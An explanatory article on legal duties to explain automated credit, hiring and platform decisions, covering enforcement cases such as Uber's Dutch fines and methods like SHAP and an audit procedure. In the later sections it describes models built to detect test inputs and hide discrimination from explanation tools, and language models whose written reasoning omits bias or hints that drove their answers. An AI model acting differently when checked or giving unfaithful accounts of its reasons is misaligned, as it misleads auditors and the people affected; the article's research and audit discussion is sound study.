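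Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which auditors checked at YouTube and other platforms, requires a platform to list its main recommendation criteria in its terms and conditions and explain why they matter. The platform doesn't have to tell a user why a particular video appeared. Small companies are generally exempt. Under a similar rule, a bank could publish "income, debts, repayment history" as its criteria without explaining its decision about any individual customer.

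### The duties compared

| Duty and status | Who must explain | To whom | When | What | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA, in force | Lender | Applicant | Usually within 30 days of a complete application, or on request | Specific principal reasons | Federal regulators; applicants can sue |
| FCRA, in force | Anyone who uses a consumer report against a person | That person | When taking the adverse action | Source of the report, any credit score used, its main factors, right to dispute errors | Federal and state authorities |
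| GDPR Articles 13 and 14, in force | Company that controls the data | Person the data describe | On collection, or generally within a month if data come from elsewhere | Existence, logic and consequences of automated decisions | Data protection authorities and courts |
| GDPR Article 15, in force | Same | Same | Normally within a month of a request | The same, including how the company used the person's own data | Same |
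| GDPR Article 22, in force | Company that makes the automated decision | Person affected | When the person challenges it | Human intervention and a chance to contest; Recital 71 adds an explanation | Same |
| AI Act Article 13, from December 2027 for Annex III | Developer | Deployer | With the system | Instructions, accuracy, limits and risks | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act Article 86, in practice from December 2027 | Deployer | Person affected | On request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | National authorities |
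| DSA Article 27, in force | Online platform | Users | At all times, in its terms | Main criteria for recommendations and users' options | National regulators; the Commission for the largest platforms |
| California, from January 2027 | Business covered by the state's privacy law | Consumer, including workers and applicants | Before use, and within 45 days of a request | General description first; the person's own output and its use on request | State privacy agency and attorney general |
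| Colorado, from January 2027 | Deployer; developer supplies documents | Person affected; deployer | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Notice, the software's role, data sources and rights; reasons under the draft rules | Attorney general |

### Who checks that the explanation is true

Of the duties in the table, only Article 27 is subject to regular mandatory audits by an outside firm, and only for very large platforms. The AI Act will require an outside body to check the developer's instructions for some biometric systems and regulated products, but developers of credit and hiring tools will check their own.

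The other laws leave checking to regulators and courts. Bank examiners can look at a lender's notices, and a European data protection authority can demand evidence when someone complains. Colorado's draft rules require accurate reasons, and companies must keep records for three years, but no outsider has to test the reasons against the model. Maria's bank could tell her that her debts were too high without anyone outside the bank confirming that they had lowered her score.

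## Why explanation duties are met unevenly

When researchers, regulators and courts have checked whether companies' explanations are complete and accurate, they have often found problems. But they have checked only a few lenders, apps and platforms. There is no reliable compliance rate for the reasons US lenders give when they refuse credit, or for explanations of automated decisions in the EU.

### What the checks found

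The best evidence on credit comes from examiners at the CFPB, who can inspect a lender's models and records. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies that scored applicants with AI models, some with more than a thousand variables. The companies had not checked whether their method for choosing the reasons given in refusal notices was accurate. Examiners told them to test it, and by January 2025 the companies had changed their policies and reported on their tests.

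The CFPB did not publish how many notices gave wrong reasons or how many lenders it examined. To keep lenders anonymous, it refers to "institutions" in the plural even when a finding may concern only one. So at least one lender was sending reasons without knowing whether they were true, but the industry's overall record is unknown.

TikTok used to tell users why it had recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these messages with automated accounts. They knew everything the accounts had done, so they could spot false reasons. One account was falsely told, for 34% of its videos, that it had commented on similar videos. Other reasons were too general to explain much, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

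The 34% covers one false reason in one app, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to explain each video, so the figure isn't a compliance rate either. The test is hard to repeat because the feature had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their review of platform audits.

For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent requests for data to the makers of 225 mobile apps in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. The makers fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, depending on the round. The share was lower at the end of the study than when the GDPR took effect in 2018. These requests were for copies of data, which are easier to supply than explanations.

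For *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022), volunteers in five European countries asked 26 insurers how they set premiums, and the answers had omissions and other shortcomings. The sample is too small to show how insurers in general respond.

### Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have used the GDPR to ask how software scored them, assigned them work and closed their accounts. In March 2021 a district court in Amsterdam found that the drivers' request for all their data from Ola was too general. But it ordered Ola to give them access to the information behind their earnings profiles and fraud probability scores, according to *District Court of Amsterdam*, a summary by the EU agency Eurofound. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Ola to explain how it used those profiles and scores in automated decisions, according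 to a report in the AI Incident Database.

The appeal court also ordered Uber to tell the dismissed drivers which factors had counted in the decision and, at an aggregate level, how heavily. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union in the case, says that Uber responded only with more detail about how its staff had reviewed the decisions. In October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had not obeyed the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then, the penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient.

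A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection regulator CNIL, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not explained the decisions in enough detail for drivers to understand or challenge them, its spokesman said in Newman's *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (2026).

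Uber plans to appeal. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company denies ever automating permanent removals. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine covers the automated decisions as well as the poor information, so a €10 million fine from December 2023, which dealt only with how Uber informed drivers, is a better guide to what a bad explanation alone would cost.

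### Human reviewers, vague standards and trade secrets

Some duties apply only when software decides alone, so a company may escape them by having an employee approve the result. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, and the first court agreed. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the appeal court found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber made the same argument in the penalty case and lost.

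The drivers won only because a court examined how the reviews worked. Someone who receives a rejection can't see whether an employee studied the file or just clicked "approve", so they can't tell whether the company owes them an explanation.

Even when a duty clearly applies, companies may not know how much they have to explain. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a list of factors, their weights or a description of the whole model. The Amsterdam court wanted factors and aggregate weights. The EU's Court of Justice later said it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A company could give one of these explanations without giving the other. Dexe and colleagues also found that the GDPR's language versions differ in ways that could lead insurers to interpret the duty differently. The Dutch authority has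 promised more guidance on the right to explanation, according to the law firm CMS.

When a duty to explain is vaguely worded, companies have reason to give short answers, because those that say too little are usually first ordered to say more. They can then resist the order by citing trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court rejected that argument for information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. Uber kept using the argument, and the judge in the penalty case wrote that the company might be withholding information deliberately to avoid revealing how its business makes money.

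Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because a driver who knows exactly how long a detour must be to trigger a suspension can stay just below the limit. But the court had asked for factors and aggregate weights, which reveal much less than exact limits. Refusing also cost Uber little, since at €4,000 a day the penalties would have taken about 565 years to equal the 2026 fine.

### Companies that can't explain and people who don't ask

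Some deployers can't give a full explanation because another company built the model. US lenders must give reasons even when a third party supplies the model, according to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's summary of a CFPB circular. In the EU's SCHUFA case, the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

A deployer can try to infer the reasons itself by sending the model many slightly different applications and comparing the scores, but that may take more queries than its contract allows. The deployer may also know too little about the developer's data to judge which factors were unusual about a particular applicant.

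Enforcement often depends on the people affected, who may not know that software scored them. Uber's drivers, however, noticed when the app stopped giving them work, and they had organised support. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the largest fine came six years later. Even these drivers had trouble getting information. CNIL's *UBER*, which describes the €10 million fine, reports that a request form was too hard to reach in the drivers' app and that replies came in a format that wasn't accessible.

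A job applicant rejected by an unseen score has much less information on which to base a complaint, which may help explain why New York received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Drivers may also not notice decisions that don't cut off their access completely. A Dutch class action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, now challenges how Uber's software sets pay and assigns rides. The CFPB's examiners, by contrast, didn't have to wait for a borrower to suspect that a refusal notice was wrong.

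### One applicant, two main reasons

A company that wants to comply still has to work out why its model refused someone. Many AI models combine so many variables that nobody can determine the reasons for a decision by inspecting the model. Companies therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. These explanations can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without naming the factors that drove the model's output.

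Even a very simple model can have more than one defensible explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US credit rule, describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average of all applicants instead. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results to either.

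Suppose a lender adds up points for payment history and account age, and approves anyone with at least 75. An applicant gets 40 points for payment history and 20 for account age, a total of 60.

| | Payment history | Account age | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 40 | 20 | |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 50 | 27 | |
| Applicant's shortfall | **10** | 7 | Payment history |
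| Average of all applicants | 42 | 26 | |
| Applicant's shortfall | 2 | **6** | Account age |

Both answers follow the commentary, but an applicant would respond to them differently. An applicant who hears about payment history might look for errors in the record or pay bills on time, while one who hears about account age can only wait. Neither factor fully explains the refusal. If the applicant matched the barely approved group on payment history alone, the total would rise to 70, which is still too low.

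This lender could list both reasons, but a lender with a thousand variables can't list them all. The CFPB has said that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Two methods could then give the same applicant two lists of four reasons with none in common.

The choice of comparison group also affects SHAP, one of the most widely used post-hoc methods. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and a group's average score, and divides it among the factors. For a model that only adds up points, each factor's share is:

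contribution = the person's points for the factor − the group's average points for it

In the example, the contributions are −10 and −7 compared with barely approved applicants, and −2 and −6 compared with all applicants. These are the shortfalls in the table with a minus sign. Most AI models are harder to divide up because their factors interact. A missed payment might count more against someone with a new account, so the penalty belongs partly to each factor. SHAP deals with this by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging the effects. The result also depends on how the method treats factors that usually go together, such as age and length of credit history.

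Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into conflicting explanations from these methods.

Developers can also build a model to mislead these methods. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model with artificial combinations of people's data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detected many of these artificial cases, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The models discriminated in real cases but used a harmless factor in the artificial ones, so the explanations often named the harmless factor. A lender using such a model could therefore hide discrimination from an auditor who checks only these explanations.

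### Reasons written by language models

A company can also have a language model assess an application and write out its reasons. These are easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but the model generates them like any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what drove the decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. The models' written reasoning contained no sign of this bias. An employer that gave this reasoning to a rejected applicant would be providing a fluent but incomplete explanation.

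In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer be typical. But an auditor could test a current hiring tool the same way, by changing one detail in a CV, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

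Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in learned a lot about the agents' motives from it. They could compare it with what the agents did, which a rejected applicant usually can't do.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't understand it. State and colleagues asked GDPR experts to act as legal adviser to a fictional bank and judge four kinds of explanation for a loan refusal. The researchers had trained a real model on German credit data, and it was right about 82% of the time. They contacted about thirty experts, of whom nine completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

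Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of the three explanations of the individual decision. They judged each one twice, once for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and once for a customer it had rated wrongly.

| Explanation | What the experts saw | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the whole model | A chart of the factors that matter most overall | Unclear to an average customer and no help in contesting the decision |
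| SHAP for one decision | Charts of how each factor affected the customer's result | Split on whether it was clear; poor for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair |
| DiCE | Two examples of changes that would have led to approval | Mostly unclear to an average customer, but a small majority thought it would help in contesting the decision |
| LORE | One rule that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval | Evenly split on whether it was clear; too little information about the reasons |

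State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision, and several wanted plain text instead of charts. One expert thought that DiCE would please customers by showing them how to qualify for a loan, but wouldn't help them tell whether the bank had discriminated. The experts' answers hardly changed when the model had made a mistake.

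The study had nine participants, only four of whom judged LORE, which is too few to rank the methods. Its general finding is more convincing, because ordinary customers would probably find the charts even harder than GDPR experts did. The researchers also assumed that the bank was honest and that its explanations matched the model. A real bank could try several methods and send the reasons least likely to cause a dispute.

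### Simpler models or tests of results

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the same as the model. She also argues that complex models are often unnecessary for data that fit in a table, such as credit records. Her team entered a readable model in a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

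Readable models would largely solve the problem of faithfulness, since a lender could show an applicant the whole calculation. But they wouldn't settle which reason is the main one. The lender in the earlier example used a model that only adds up points, and the applicant could still be given two different main reasons. A model with a thousand variables is also hard to read, even if it combines them simply. And a company that sells a short formula has a stronger reason to keep it secret.

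Regulators can also rely less on explanations and test the results, as the CFPB did with credit card lenders. Examiners found that the lenders' underwriting and pricing led to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants. They then used open-source software to look for alternative models built with the same machine learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed able to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

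Refusal notices would not have revealed this, because every notice could give accurate reasons even if the model disadvantaged one group more than necessary. But outcome tests cannot replace individual reasons. If Maria's bank refused her because of another person's missed payments, a group average would not show the mistake.

Lenders and employers should test results whatever model they use. For decisions based on tables of data, there is also a good case for starting with a readable model and making the developer show that a complex one is more accurate. Sometimes the complex model will be more accurate, which may save some people from a wrongful refusal. A company that chooses it for that reason should have to test its explanations.

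### How an auditor could test explanations

Most audits companies now undergo don't test explanations of individual decisions. Auditors of large online platforms do check the general description of how recommendations work. Solarova and colleagues warn that such audits can become circular if auditors rely on explanations from the system they are auditing, since those explanations may be false. The CFPB's examinations of car-loan companies came closest to a real check, but the examiners told the lenders to do the testing.

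An outside auditor could test a lender's refusal notices like this:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of refusals and gets the notices, the applicants' data and the version of the model that scored them.
2. The auditor runs the model again and confirms that it gives the same scores.
3. For each notice, the auditor changes the factors it names to values typical of approved applicants and measures how much the score rises. The auditor then does the same with factors the notice leaves out. If one of those raises the score much more, the notice has probably omitted a principal reason.
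4. The auditor repeats the lender's explanation method with another reasonable comparison group and counts how often the main reasons change.
5. The auditor tries the method on a model whose reasons are already known, such as a simple points system, to see whether it finds them.
6. The auditor asks ordinary customers to read some of the notices and say what they would do next.

An auditor could estimate the share of faulty notices to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from a sample of about 385. They would need applicants' records and a way to run the model, but not its weights. For a platform that explains its recommendations, the auditor could use automated accounts, as Mousavi and colleagues did.

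In the third step, changing one factor and leaving the rest alone may produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The model's score for that person would mean little, so the auditor should use combinations that occur among real applicants. The auditor also needs to know how much an omitted factor must affect the score to count as a principal reason, and how many faulty notices are too many. Regulation B doesn't give a figure for either, so a regulator would have to set them, or the lender and the auditor would have to agree on them before the test.
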